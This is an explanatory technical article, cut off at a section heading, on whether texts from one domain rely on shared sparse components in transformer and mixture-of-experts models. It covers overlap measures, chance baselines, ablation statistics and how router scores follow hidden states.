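# Input domains and sparse internal pathways in transformer models: the evidence for a link

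## What it means for a domain to have its own pathway

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. The largest have trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but a given text may depend on only a small part of them. Do texts on the same subject depend on the same part? A model could handle medical questions mostly with one set of internal parts and computer code mostly with another, use the same parts for both, or use a new combination for every text.

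A *domain* is a class of inputs that people group under one label, such as mathematics, medicine, code or a language. A *component* is any internal part of the model that one can count as used or unused. The *pathway* of an input is the set of components, across all layers, that matter for it. Many of these components sit side by side in the same layer, so a pathway is not a single track. *Coupling* means that inputs of one domain share a small pathway that differs from the pathways of other domains.

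### The parts of a transformer

A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds more vectors to it. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's *hidden state*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Components read from it through a linear map (a matrix multiplication) and write to it by adding their output. What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component removes it, so a component in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 30. Because the stream is a sum, one can also measure how much each component contributed, and the idea of a pathway depends on this.

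For some recent models, describing the stream as a plain sum is an approximation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a widened stream with learned mixing between layers. According to the announcement by Kimi (2026), layers in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, retrieve earlier representations selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly.

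Each layer has two stages, attention and then an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network" or FFN). With $X$ for the hidden states that enter the layer and LN for a rescaling step,

$$H = X + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(X)), \qquad Y = H + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(H)).$$

Attention moves information between tokens through several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Each head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and, separately, what to copy from them. In "Tom lost the chart because he", for instance, a head at "he" could copy information from "Tom". Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

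The MLP block, by contrast, treats every token separately. *cMoLLM at Scale* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here $x$ is the rescaled hidden state of one token, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant vectors, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. If $u_i$ is row $i$ of $W_1$ and $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_2$, the same formula becomes a sum:

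$$\text{MLP}(x) = b_2 + \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \sigma(u_i \cdot x + b_{1,i}).$$

Each term of the sum is one *neuron*. Its activation $a_i(x)$ depends on how closely the hidden state matches the direction $u_i$, and the neuron adds $w_i$, scaled by this activation, to the stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

With ReLU, a neuron whose input is negative contributes nothing. Many current models use smoother functions, under which almost every neuron contributes a little, so a researcher has to choose a threshold for calling a neuron unused. The activation alone is also a poor guide, because a strongly active neuron with a short output vector $w_i$ changes the stream little. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, therefore multiply the activation by the length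 of $w_i$. Their models have gated MLPs, whose activations are $a(x) = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x$, where SiLU is one of the smoother functions and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

In a *dense model*, every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model replaces the single MLP block of a layer with many smaller ones, the *experts*, and runs only a few of them for each token. A *router* makes the selection. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the usual version in two steps. The router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $P$ with one row per expert, which gives one score per expert, and keeps the set $S(x)$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

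$$g(x) = Px, \qquad S(x) = \text{top-}k\,\big(g(x)\big).$$

The layer then adds up the outputs of those experts, with weights $s_e(x)$ that it computes from the scores:

$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{e \in S(x)} s_e(x)\,\text{MLP}_e(x).$$

Each expert is a sum over neurons, so the whole layer is too, and every neuron in an unselected expert contributes exactly zero. Many designs add *shared experts*, which run for every token regardless of routing.

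The number of experts used per token varies a good deal between models. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) lists 8 of 128 for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and 4 of 32 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Choosing 8 experts from 128 allows about 1.4 trillion different sets in a single layer, so there are far more possible routes than experts. Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its experts. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 16 of 896 routed experts per token and 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, or just under 4%. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router maps 7,168 dimensions to 896 scores, each expert has 3,072 neurons, and two shared experts run beside the routed ones. The experts selected for one token in one layer therefore contain about 49,000 of that layer's roughly 2.75 million routed neurons.

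*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains that, without intervention, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers counter this with *load balancing*, a training rule that pushes the router to use all experts about equally.

A "component" can be an attention head, an MLP block, an expert or a neuron, and the numbers of these differ greatly. The dense models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A pattern at one of these scales may not appear at another.

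### Four claims in one

The statement that mathematics has its own pathway bundles four claims:

- Sparsity: only a few components matter for any one mathematical text.
- Consistency: largely the same components matter from one mathematical text to the next.
- Specificity: texts from other domains rely on other components.
- Causal importance: the model needs those components, and does worse at mathematics without them.

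A model can be sparse without consistently using the same experts for a domain. If a router picked 8 of 128 experts at random for every token, each token would use one sixteenth of the experts, but two mathematical texts would use the same experts only by chance.

In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function (a formula that scatters its inputs over the available slots) assigns experts by the token's number in the vocabulary, regardless of context. This rule would still produce some consistency across many texts in a domain. Mathematical texts, for example, share tokens such as "=" and "therefore", so they would share experts as well. A domain can thus have a recognisable profile of expert use through its vocabulary alone, even though the rule encodes nothing about domains.

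Shared experts show that a pathway can be consistent within a domain without being specific to it. The MoE formula in *EMO* (2026) includes their outputs in the sum for every token, so every mathematical text and every poem uses them. A dense model could behave the same way if a few MLP blocks contributed most of the output for all inputs.

A pathway can be specific to a domain in that the domain uses different components from other domains, or in that removing those components hurts the domain more than it hurts others. Either claim needs a baseline. Under the lottery router, mathematics and code share few experts, but so do two mathematical texts. Low overlap between domains is evidence of specificity only if overlap within a domain is higher.

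Training could produce two groups of experts that are near copies of each other, with the router sending mathematics to one group and code to the other. A recording of expert choices would show two cleanly separated pathways. But if the mathematics group were switched off and the router fell back on the other, the answers would hardly change. The pathways would therefore have specificity but not causal importance. Near-copy experts are a known training failure, which Wang and colleagues call expert homogenization. They mention that the developers of DeepSeek-V3 looked for it by removing the top experts and measuring how much the model's performance dropped.

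Causal importance does not imply the other claims either. If a model spread mathematics across all its components, so that losing any one of them hurt performance, every component would be important and the pathway would not be sparse. A first-layer block that turns raw tokens into a form later layers can use would be essential for mathematics, but only because it is essential for everything. Li and Subramani make this objection to studies that stop after showing that an *ablation* (switching off a component or replacing its activation) lowers performance on the task of interest.

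The practical uses of pathways depend on different claims about them. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, and a set of components that is active for every task explains little about any one of them. Pruning, which removes parameters to save memory and time, relies on consistency, because keeping the components that mattered in one sample of medical text assumes that they will matter in the next. Model editing changes selected weights to alter one fact or behaviour, and it has side effects if the same weights serve unrelated tasks.

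### One component, several features

Two domains can also use the same component for different purposes. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a *feature* is roughly a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*, and it could explain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated features.

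Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active together. Five features can be represented in a plane by five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active, a reading along its own arrow gives 1, while the two neighbouring arrows give a false reading of about 0.31, which a threshold can filter out. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads only about 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so the network would identify the wrong feature. In the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, which compressed five features into two dimensions, networks trained on dense features represented only the two most important ones, and the others were represented too once the features became sparse.

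Features from distant domains rarely occur together, so they are good candidates for sharing a neuron. A neuron that responds to both chemical formulas and legal citations would count as overlap between chemistry and law, even though the two uses are unrelated. Lasy and colleagues extend the idea to whole experts. They divide a domain such as medical text into *micro-domains* (anatomy, diseases, medical procedures) and point out that real text has far more micro-domains than any layer has experts, so several must share an expert. Whether the micro-domains that share an expert are related has to be measured.

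Researchers try to undo superposition with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller-purpose network trained on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$ and then tries to rebuild $x$:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

TopK keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the squared reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Ideally, each entry of $z$ stands for a single concept. Researchers can use these entries as another unit for describing a pathway, but the description is only as accurate as the reconstruction.

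### What makes two inputs similar

The idea that similar inputs share a pathway is ambiguous, because inputs can be similar in different respects. Consider four short texts, which serve here as an illustration and not as a finding about any model:

1. Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils at $4 each and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?
2. 20 − 3 × 4 =
3. Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils and a birthday card, and walks home in the rain.
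4. Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational.

People would label the shopping problem, the bare sum and the proof as mathematics. But the shopping problem's hidden states may well be closer to those of the story about the walk home, at least in the early layers, where Wang and colleagues expect the hidden state to depend mainly on the token itself. The usual language model processes text from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The problem and the story both open with "Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils", so their hidden states and pathways are identical over those words, however the complete texts are labelled.

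The example also shows that whether two texts have "nearby hidden states" depends on which hidden states are compared. A transformer has a hidden state for every token at every layer, and two texts can be close at one layer and far apart at another. To compare whole texts, researchers have to average over tokens or pick one position, and that choice can change the answer.

A third possibility is that the pathway follows the computation an input requires. The shopping problem and the bare sum both require subtracting 12 from 20, while the proof does not, although it carries the same label. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes a view of this kind, in which the same components recall capital cities whether the question concerns France or Germany. Lasy and colleagues similarly distinguish input similarity from functional similarity, which means that two tokens need the same transformation next.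 They leave open which of the two determines the choice of experts. The format of a task may matter in the same way. Multiple-choice questions in medicine and mathematics both end with selecting a letter, and Zhou and colleagues treat format as a dimension separate from content.

Required computation is the hardest of these to define. One can write out the steps of arithmetic in advance, but nobody has a comparable list for "medicine", and a model may reach an answer by different steps than a person would. If researchers inferred the required computation from the active components, the claim would be circular.

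An MLP block or an ordinary router receives only the hidden state, so a label or a required computation can affect its behaviour only through the hidden state. (Attention heads also use the hidden states of earlier tokens, and the hash rule in DeepSeek-V4 does not use hidden states at all.) The open question is whether the similarity between hidden states depends on subject matter, vocabulary, or the computation that comes next. Comparing a mathematics dataset with a medical one cannot settle this, because the two differ in all three respects. That requires inputs that match in one respect and differ in the others, such as the same subtraction posed once about pencils and once about doses of a drug.

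## How overlap between pathways is measured

To test for coupling, researchers represent each text or collection of texts as a set of model components and count how many components two sets share. They choose a type of component, score each one, keep the highest-scoring fraction $r$, and compare the resulting sets within and across domains. Each step involves choices, so two careful groups can get different answers from the same model.

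### From a text to a set of components

Studies measure overlap in units as large as an MLP block or as small as one weight. Li and Subramani ran the same procedure twice, once on attention heads and MLP blocks and once on neurons. Zhou and colleagues used neurons inside experts, while Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, used whole experts. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, used single entries of the weight matrices.

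The simplest scores add up activity. For neuron $i$ of an expert and a collection of texts $D$, Zhou and colleagues compute

$$I_i(D) = \|w_i\|\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big[p(t)\,a_i(t)\big]^2},$$

where $t$ runs over all tokens, $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ is its output vector and $p(t)$ is the weight that the router gives to the neuron's expert (zero if the router does not select it). The sum grows with the number of tokens the expert receives as well as with the strength of each response. A weak neuron in a busy expert can therefore outrank a strong one in a quiet expert. For whole experts, the routing weight itself can serve as the score. Wang, Xu and colleagues average it over the inputs of a domain, and they use the router's complete output, before the top-$k$ cut, so an expert that narrowly misses selection still gets some credit.

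Activity alone does not show that a component helped to produce the answer. *Attribution* estimates this from pairs of inputs: a clean input $x$ and a corrupted input $x'$ of the same form but with a different answer. In Li and Subramani's addition task, "Compute: 47 + 63 =" might be paired with some other sum. One could copy a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and see how far the probability of the right answer moves, but that takes a separate run for every component. A gradient gives an approximate score for all of them at once:

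$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c},$$

where $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$ and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer.

Because of the first factor, a component that behaves identically on both inputs scores zero, however essential it is. If a neuron fires equally for every sum, an activation score would place it near the top of the pathway for addition, but this attribution score would leave it out. Studies using the two scores can therefore find different pathways in the same model without either being wrong.

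The next step is to choose a cutoff. Zhou and colleagues keep the top 1%, 3.125%, 6.25% or 12.5% of the neurons in each layer. Li and Subramani keep the top 1% to 30% of units across the whole model, so some layers can contribute many units and others almost none.

### Shared fraction, Jaccard index and chance

For two sets $A$ and $B$ of equal size $k$, the *shared fraction* is

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k},$$

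and the *Jaccard index* divides the same overlap by the size of the union:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The sets have $sk$ members in common, so the union has $2k - sk$ members and

$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}, \qquad s = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

Two sets that share half their members have a Jaccard index of only 0.33, and a shared fraction of 0.75 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.60. Comparing a shared fraction from one paper with a Jaccard index from another makes the second model look less consistent than it is. (The conversion is exact for one pair of sets. For averages over many pairs it is a rough guide: if half the pairs are identical and half are disjoint, both averages are 0.5.)

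Some overlap arises by luck. If each set is a random fraction $r$ of $n$ units, a member of $A$ also belongs to $B$ with probability $r$, so the expected shared fraction is $r$. The expected Jaccard index is about $r/(2-r)$. *Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (2020) gives this approximation for comparing the top $k$ items of two ranked lists, in the form $k/(2n-k)$. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove a more general result for ecologists who ask whether two species tend to inhabit the same islands. If species $i$ occupies each island with probability $p_i$ and species $j$ independently with probability $p_j$, then

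$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \frac{p_i\,p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i\,p_j},$$

which becomes $r/(2-r)$ when both probabilities equal $r$. They recommend subtracting this expectation from the observed index, so that positive values mean more overlap than chance and negative values mean less, and they supply a significance test for the difference.

| Selection | Chance level of $s$ | Chance level of $J$ |
|---|---|---|
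| Top 1% of neurons | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 8 of 128 experts | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 8 of 64 experts | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| Top 30% of heads and MLP blocks | 0.300 | 0.176 |

A Jaccard index of 0.18 is therefore close to the chance level for the top 30% of heads and blocks, but about 35 times the chance level for the top 1% of neurons.

These levels assume that a random set could come from anywhere in the model. If all selected units lie in the last quarter of the layers, selecting 10% of the model's units takes 40% of the units in that quarter, and two random selections from it share 40% of their members instead of 10%. Applying the cut layer by layer removes this problem but forces every layer to contribute equally.

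Unequal set sizes distort the Jaccard index in a different way. If one set has 1,000 members and the other contains only 200 of them, the index is 0.2 even though the smaller set lies wholly inside the larger. Shomali and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the weights that a model uses for mathematics in different languages. They ranked weights once on mathematics problems and once on general language tests, and kept those that passed the cutoff only for mathematics. English had the most remaining weights and Hindi the fewest, and they name the larger English set as one possible reason for a low index between the two. Using sets of equal size would avoid this problem. Otherwise, one can report the share of the smaller set that lies in the larger, or put the actual sizes into the formula of Chung and colleagues.

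Overlap between the "top-$p$" sets that Wang and colleagues use in *The Myth of Expert Specialization* also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Each set is the smallest group of experts that accounts for a proportion $p$ of all expert use in a text. If a model used its experts almost evenly, the set for $p = 0.8$ would contain about 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.67.

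### Counting over many inputs

A domain has many inputs, and there are two ways to go from pairs of sets to a statement about all of them. One is to add up the scores over a large sample, select a single set for the domain, and compare it with the set from a separate sample. Zhou and colleagues do this with 64 documents in each sample. The other is to select a set for every input and look for the members that recur. Li and Subramani do this with 1,000 inputs per task. If $C_i$ is the set for input $i$, and $S_P$ contains the components that appear in at least a proportion $P$ of these sets, then

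$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

A Reuse@50% of 0.8 means that, on average, four fifths of one input's components are components that at least half of all inputs use.

Pairwise overlap and reuse both follow from how often each component occurs. Let $f_c$ be the proportion of inputs whose set contains component $c$, and let every set have $k$ members. For a large sample,

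$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_c f_c^2, \qquad \text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c:\,f_c \ge P} f_c,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average shared fraction of two inputs. Reuse has a hard threshold and pairwise overlap does not. If every component in use occurred in 49% of the inputs, Reuse@50% would be zero, although any two inputs would share about half their components. A reuse of zero therefore does not mean that inputs have nothing in common.

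### A pool of 1,000 neurons

The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, and each mathematical input uses 100 neurons picked at random from a fixed pool of 1,000 of them.

Two such inputs share about 10 of their 100 neurons, compared with 1 expected by luck alone, because each neuron in one input's set has a 10% chance of being in the other's. Each pool neuron occurs in about 10% of the inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 100 occurrences, give or take 10. No neuron comes near the 500 needed for a 50% consensus, so Reuse@50% is zero. A researcher using these measures would report that mathematical inputs mostly use different neurons and that mathematics has no common core.

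If a researcher adds up the activity over 64 inputs, the chance that a given pool neuron appears in none of them is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%, so the sample misses about one neuron of the pool. The same is true of a second sample of 64 inputs. If the researcher then selects the 1,000 most active neurons in each sample, the two sets share about 998 neurons, and the researcher would now report that mathematics uses the same neurons every time.

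Both reports are correct, because the domain has a stable pool of neurons and each input uses a small, unpredictable part of it. The pool matters for pruning, since one could remove the other 9,000 neurons without reducing the model's performance in mathematics. Someone who wants to explain a single answer needs the 100 neurons behind it, and the sets used by other inputs would be a poor guide to those.

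The size of the cut matters almost as much as the averaging. All pool neurons are equally useful here, so noise determines which of them rank highest in a given sample.

| Neurons selected per sample | Shared fraction of two averaged samples | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | about 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 500 (5%) | about 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 (10%) | about 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 (20%) | about 0.56 | 0.20 |

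(The last row assumes that random neurons outside the pool fill the remaining 1,000 places.) An averaged study finds the pool only if its cut is close to the pool's size, which nobody knows beforehand. This is a good reason to report several cuts, as both Zhou and colleagues and Li and Subramani do.

Suppose that computer code has its own pool of 1,000 neurons, chosen independently, so that the two pools share about 100 neurons. A mathematical input and a piece of code then have about 1 neuron in 100 in common, compared with 10 in 100 for two mathematical inputs. For averaged samples of 1,000 neurons, the overlap is 0.10 across domains and about 1.00 within a domain. The ratio is ten to one in both cases, but the absolute numbers look like weak coupling in a study that compares single inputs and near-perfect coupling in one that compares averaged samples.

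Averaging can also hide a difference between domains. Suppose a model has four experts and each input uses two. Mathematical inputs use either experts 1 and 2 or experts 3 and 4, while code uses either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, with each pair equally likely within its domain. Both domains then use every expert half the time, so their average profiles are identical. The average pairwise overlap is also 0.5 both within and across domains. But no mathematical input uses the same pair of experts as a code input, so comparing complete combinations would distinguish the domains without error.

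### Statistics for routing profiles

Studies of experts often record how much a text uses each expert, not just which experts it uses. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization*, Wang and colleagues count how often a text uses each expert, turn the counts into shares $q$, and take the cosine similarity of two texts, $q \cdot q' / (\|q\|\,\|q'\|)$. Because shares are never negative, a similarity of 0 is not a natural baseline for unrelated texts, and two texts that each use all experts evenly reach the maximum of 1.

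The *silhouette score* measures how well separated the domains are. For one input, let $d_{\text{own}}$ be its average distance to the other inputs of its domain and $d_{\text{near}}$ its average distance to the inputs of the closest other domain. Its score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{near}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\, d_{\text{near}})}.$$

A silhouette value near 1 means a compact, isolated domain, 0 means no separation, and a negative value means that the input is closer to another domain than to its own. Wang, Xu and colleagues measure distance as one minus the cosine similarity of routing weights, average the silhouette over each domain, and use the averages to choose domains with routing distinctive enough to analyse further. In the pool example, with neuron sets instead of routing weights, the distance is 0.90 between two mathematical inputs and 0.99 between a mathematical input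 and a piece of code. The silhouette is 0.09, although the two pools hardly overlap. A low silhouette can therefore come from variety within a domain as well as from sharing between domains.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also compute the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income. With $c_i$ as the average routing weight of expert $i$ and $E$ experts in the layer,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|}{2E\sum_i c_i}.$$

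The Gini coefficient $G$ is 0 if all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 if one expert receives everything. For a single domain, a high value shows only that routing is sparse. Wang, Xu and colleagues compute $G$ on the average over all domains, so it also reflects sharing, because the average weights would be more even if domains used separate experts. $G$ also depends on the number of experts. If 8 experts shared all the weight equally, $G$ would be 0.875 in a layer of 64 experts and 0.94 in a layer of 128, so a higher coefficient in the larger layer does not necessarily mean that the router behaves differently.

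### Statistics for ablation

To test causal importance, Li and Subramani set the activations of a task's consensus set $S_P$ to zero and measure the model's accuracy. Removing any large set of components does some damage, so they also remove a random set of the same size, drawn from outside $S_P$ and with the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks. They define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(S_P\ \text{removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}.$$

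If a model scores 80% intact, 72% without the random set and 20% without the task's own set, necessity is $(72 - 20)/80 = 0.65$.

For specificity, Li and Subramani use the *specificity gap*. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they remove the set belonging to task $B$. With $m$ tasks in all,

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

If addition loses 60 points when its own consensus set is removed and an average of 55 when other tasks' sets are removed, the gap is 5 points, and nearly all of the damage is general. Both losses are measured on the same task, so a task doesn't show a larger gap just because it is fragile. Set size can still distort the gap, because consensus sets differ in size between tasks and removing a larger set usually does more harm.

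Zero is also an unusual value for many components, so some of the damage from zeroing an activation may come only from how unusual the value is. *Mean ablation* instead replaces the activation with its average over other inputs. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with this method.

### Neurons inside shared experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, neurons can overlap because the experts containing them overlap. Suppose a layer has 10 experts of 100 neurons each, and a researcher selects 100 neurons for each of two samples of medical text. Both selections include 50 neurons from expert 3 and 50 from expert 7. Even if the neurons were chosen at random within each expert, the two sets would share half their members on average, five times the overlap expected if both sets were drawn at random from the whole layer.

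Zhou and colleagues therefore use a stricter baseline, which keeps the number of neurons that each expert contributes. If expert $e$ has $N$ neurons and contributes $c_e$ to one set and $c'_e$ to the other, the expected shared fraction is

$$s_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e \frac{c_e\,c'_e}{N}.$$

Overlap above this level means that the samples agree on neurons within experts and not just on the experts.

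Across domains they ask the opposite question, whether routing could explain all of the difference. If the neurons of an expert had the same order of importance in every domain, two domains would differ only in how many neurons each expert contributed, and their shared fraction would be

$$s_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_e \min(c_e,\, c'_e).$$

That is the maximum overlap for two sets with these counts. An observed value well below it suggests that the domains use different neurons even within the experts they share. Sampling noise also lowers the observed value, so one should compare it with the overlap between two samples from a single domain.

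### What else can produce or hide overlap

Factors unrelated to subject matter can cause inputs from two domains to share components or to use different ones.

**Prompt template.** If every prompt opens with the same 40 tokens of instructions and continues with a 60-token question, 40% of the recorded routing is identical across domains. Researchers can exclude those positions or feed the model raw text, as Zhou and colleagues did. Instructions that follow the question are harder to handle because their tokens are the same in every prompt but their hidden states depend on the question. The best check is to run the same questions with and without the template.

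To separate the effect of vocabulary from that of context, Zhou and colleagues recompute overlap using only token types that occur in all of their text samples. Only 6 to 11 types do, covering about 9% to 16% of all positions. Any remaining difference between domains must come from the context around these tokens, though a handful of very common tokens may not represent the rest. *The Myth of Expert Specialization* includes a smaller version of this test, using the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context.

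Comparing medical multiple-choice questions with free-form code mixes differences in subject with differences in format. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compare domains within one format, and formats within one domain. These comparisons are still imperfect because the mathematics multiple-choice group includes science questions, and the Chinese groups differ from the others in language as well as content. Using a single format does not remove its influence, so Wang, Xu and colleagues, whose main data are all multiple-choice, added a check on ordinary web text in ten languages.

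Expert profiles look more alike for longer texts. Under the lottery router, which picks 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, a text of 50 tokens uses about 123 of the 128 experts at least once. The cosine similarity between the expert profiles of two unrelated texts of $T$ tokens is then roughly $T/(T+15)$, or 0.5 for 15 tokens and 0.99 for 1,000. Comparisons should use texts of equal length and include a random baseline of that length. Length also matters in models that write long answers, because expert use recorded on the prompt may not represent expert use in the answer. *The Myth of Expert Specialization* therefore follows expert use from the prompt into the generated text.

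Wang, Xu and colleagues record routing at the final token of the input unless they state otherwise. This is sensible because only the final token can draw on the complete input. But in multiple-choice prompts, the final token is often the same for every question, such as a colon after "Answer", and the model always has to produce a letter next. Similar routing at that position is therefore weak evidence of similar routing at the tokens where the subject matter appears. Averaging over all positions, or reporting several positions separately, would show whether the result depends on using the final token.

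**Popularity.** The usual chance levels assume that all units are equally likely to be selected, but some are active for nearly every input. Suppose a router selects 8 of 128 experts, of which 4 are the same for every token and the other 4 are random. By the formula $\bar{s} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_c f_c^2$, two unrelated tokens share about 0.52 of their experts, compared with a simple chance level of 0.06. An overlap of 0.52 within a domain would therefore not be evidence of coupling. The minimum control is to compare overlap within a domain with overlap across domains, since popular units raise both. Zhou and colleagues also divide each neuron's score by the square root of the number of tokens its expert received, which leaves the neuron's typical contribution per token. They then compute an *enrichment* ratio for experts, counting only neurons that they selected for exactly one domain. If medicine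 accounts for 10% of such neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert, that expert's enrichment for medicine is 3. Popularity alone cannot raise an expert's ratio above 1 for every domain. In ablation studies, the equivalent control is to remove other units that are active equally often. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their masking experiment lacks this control, so the damage they measure could come from removing any heavily used experts.

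Attribution scores depend on how the method approximates the effect of a change and on which corrupted input it uses. Li and Subramani use two methods. One averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, because a single gradient can be close to zero even for an important component. The other changes the rules for passing the signal backwards through the network. The two methods select noticeably different components for the same task, so a claim about a domain's pathway should hold under both. Varying the corrupted input is equally informative. Swapping one sum for another isolates the components that handle particular numbers, while swapping a sum for a sentence would also pick out those that respond to arithmetic in general.

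## Theory: why similar hidden states select similar components

Similar hidden states may be enough to explain some of the consistency within a domain. An MLP block and an ordinary router both begin by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. A matrix maps nearby vectors to nearby vectors, so two tokens with similar hidden states get similar expert scores and similar neuron inputs. Even a router with random weights would do this. This couples domains to components only if hidden states are similar within a domain and different across domains.

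### From nearby hidden states to nearby scores

Let $x$ and $x'$ be the hidden states of two tokens at the same layer, and let $\Delta = x - x'$. The router gives the tokens the scores $Px$ and $Px'$, which differ by $P\Delta$. (Some load-balancing methods add a constant to each expert's score, but it cancels in the subtraction.) If $\|P\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $P$ can lengthen a vector, then

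$$\|Px - Px'\| \le \|P\|_2\,\|\Delta\|.$$

This bound can be very loose, because the direction that $P$ lengthens most may be one in which real hidden states hardly differ. Wang and colleagues therefore take the data into account. They stack the hidden states of many tokens into a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, which gives a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the data lies along each. The top $r$ directions span the *principal subspace*. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto it, then $\Delta = \Pi\Delta + (I-\Pi)\Delta$, and the triangle inequality gives

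$$\|Px - Px'\| \le \|P\,\Pi\|_2\,\|\Pi\Delta\| + \|P(I-\Pi)\Delta\|.$$

The first term is the distance between the tokens, measured within the principal subspace, times the largest factor by which $P$ can lengthen a vector in that subspace. The second term is a remainder from all other directions.

Suppose $P$ doubles lengths along direction A and multiplies them by 10 along direction B, and two tokens differ by 1 along A and by 0.01 along B. The simple bound allows a score difference of about 10. If the principal subspace contains only A, the refined bound is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. The true difference is 2.0.

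Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on the middle layer of five MoE models. They ran 16 sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, through the models and plotted the distance between hidden states against the distance between scores for all pairs of tokens. The points formed a triangle in every model. Pairs with nearby hidden states had similar scores, while pairs with distant hidden states had scores ranging from similar to very different. The outliers came from the first token of a sequence, whose hidden state is extremely large.

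In a further check on the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the principal subspace contained 1,200 of 2,048 directions, and the part of $\Delta$ outside it was tiny compared with the part inside. But the actual score differences fell far below both bounds, so the inequality is a poor guide to how similar two tokens' scores will be, and the scatter plots are better evidence.

The paper's abstract describes similar hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The inequality shows only that they are sufficient, if they are similar enough. They are not necessary, because a router has far fewer rows than columns. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it maps 2,048 dimensions to 128 scores, so two hidden states can differ along at least 1,920 dimensions without changing the scores. The wide side of the triangle contains such pairs, and the main text includes the caveat that tokens with different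 hidden states can get similar scores.

Very different scores require different hidden states. Two domains must therefore have different hidden states to use separate expert pathways, but this difference doesn't guarantee separate pathways.

### From similar scores to the same experts

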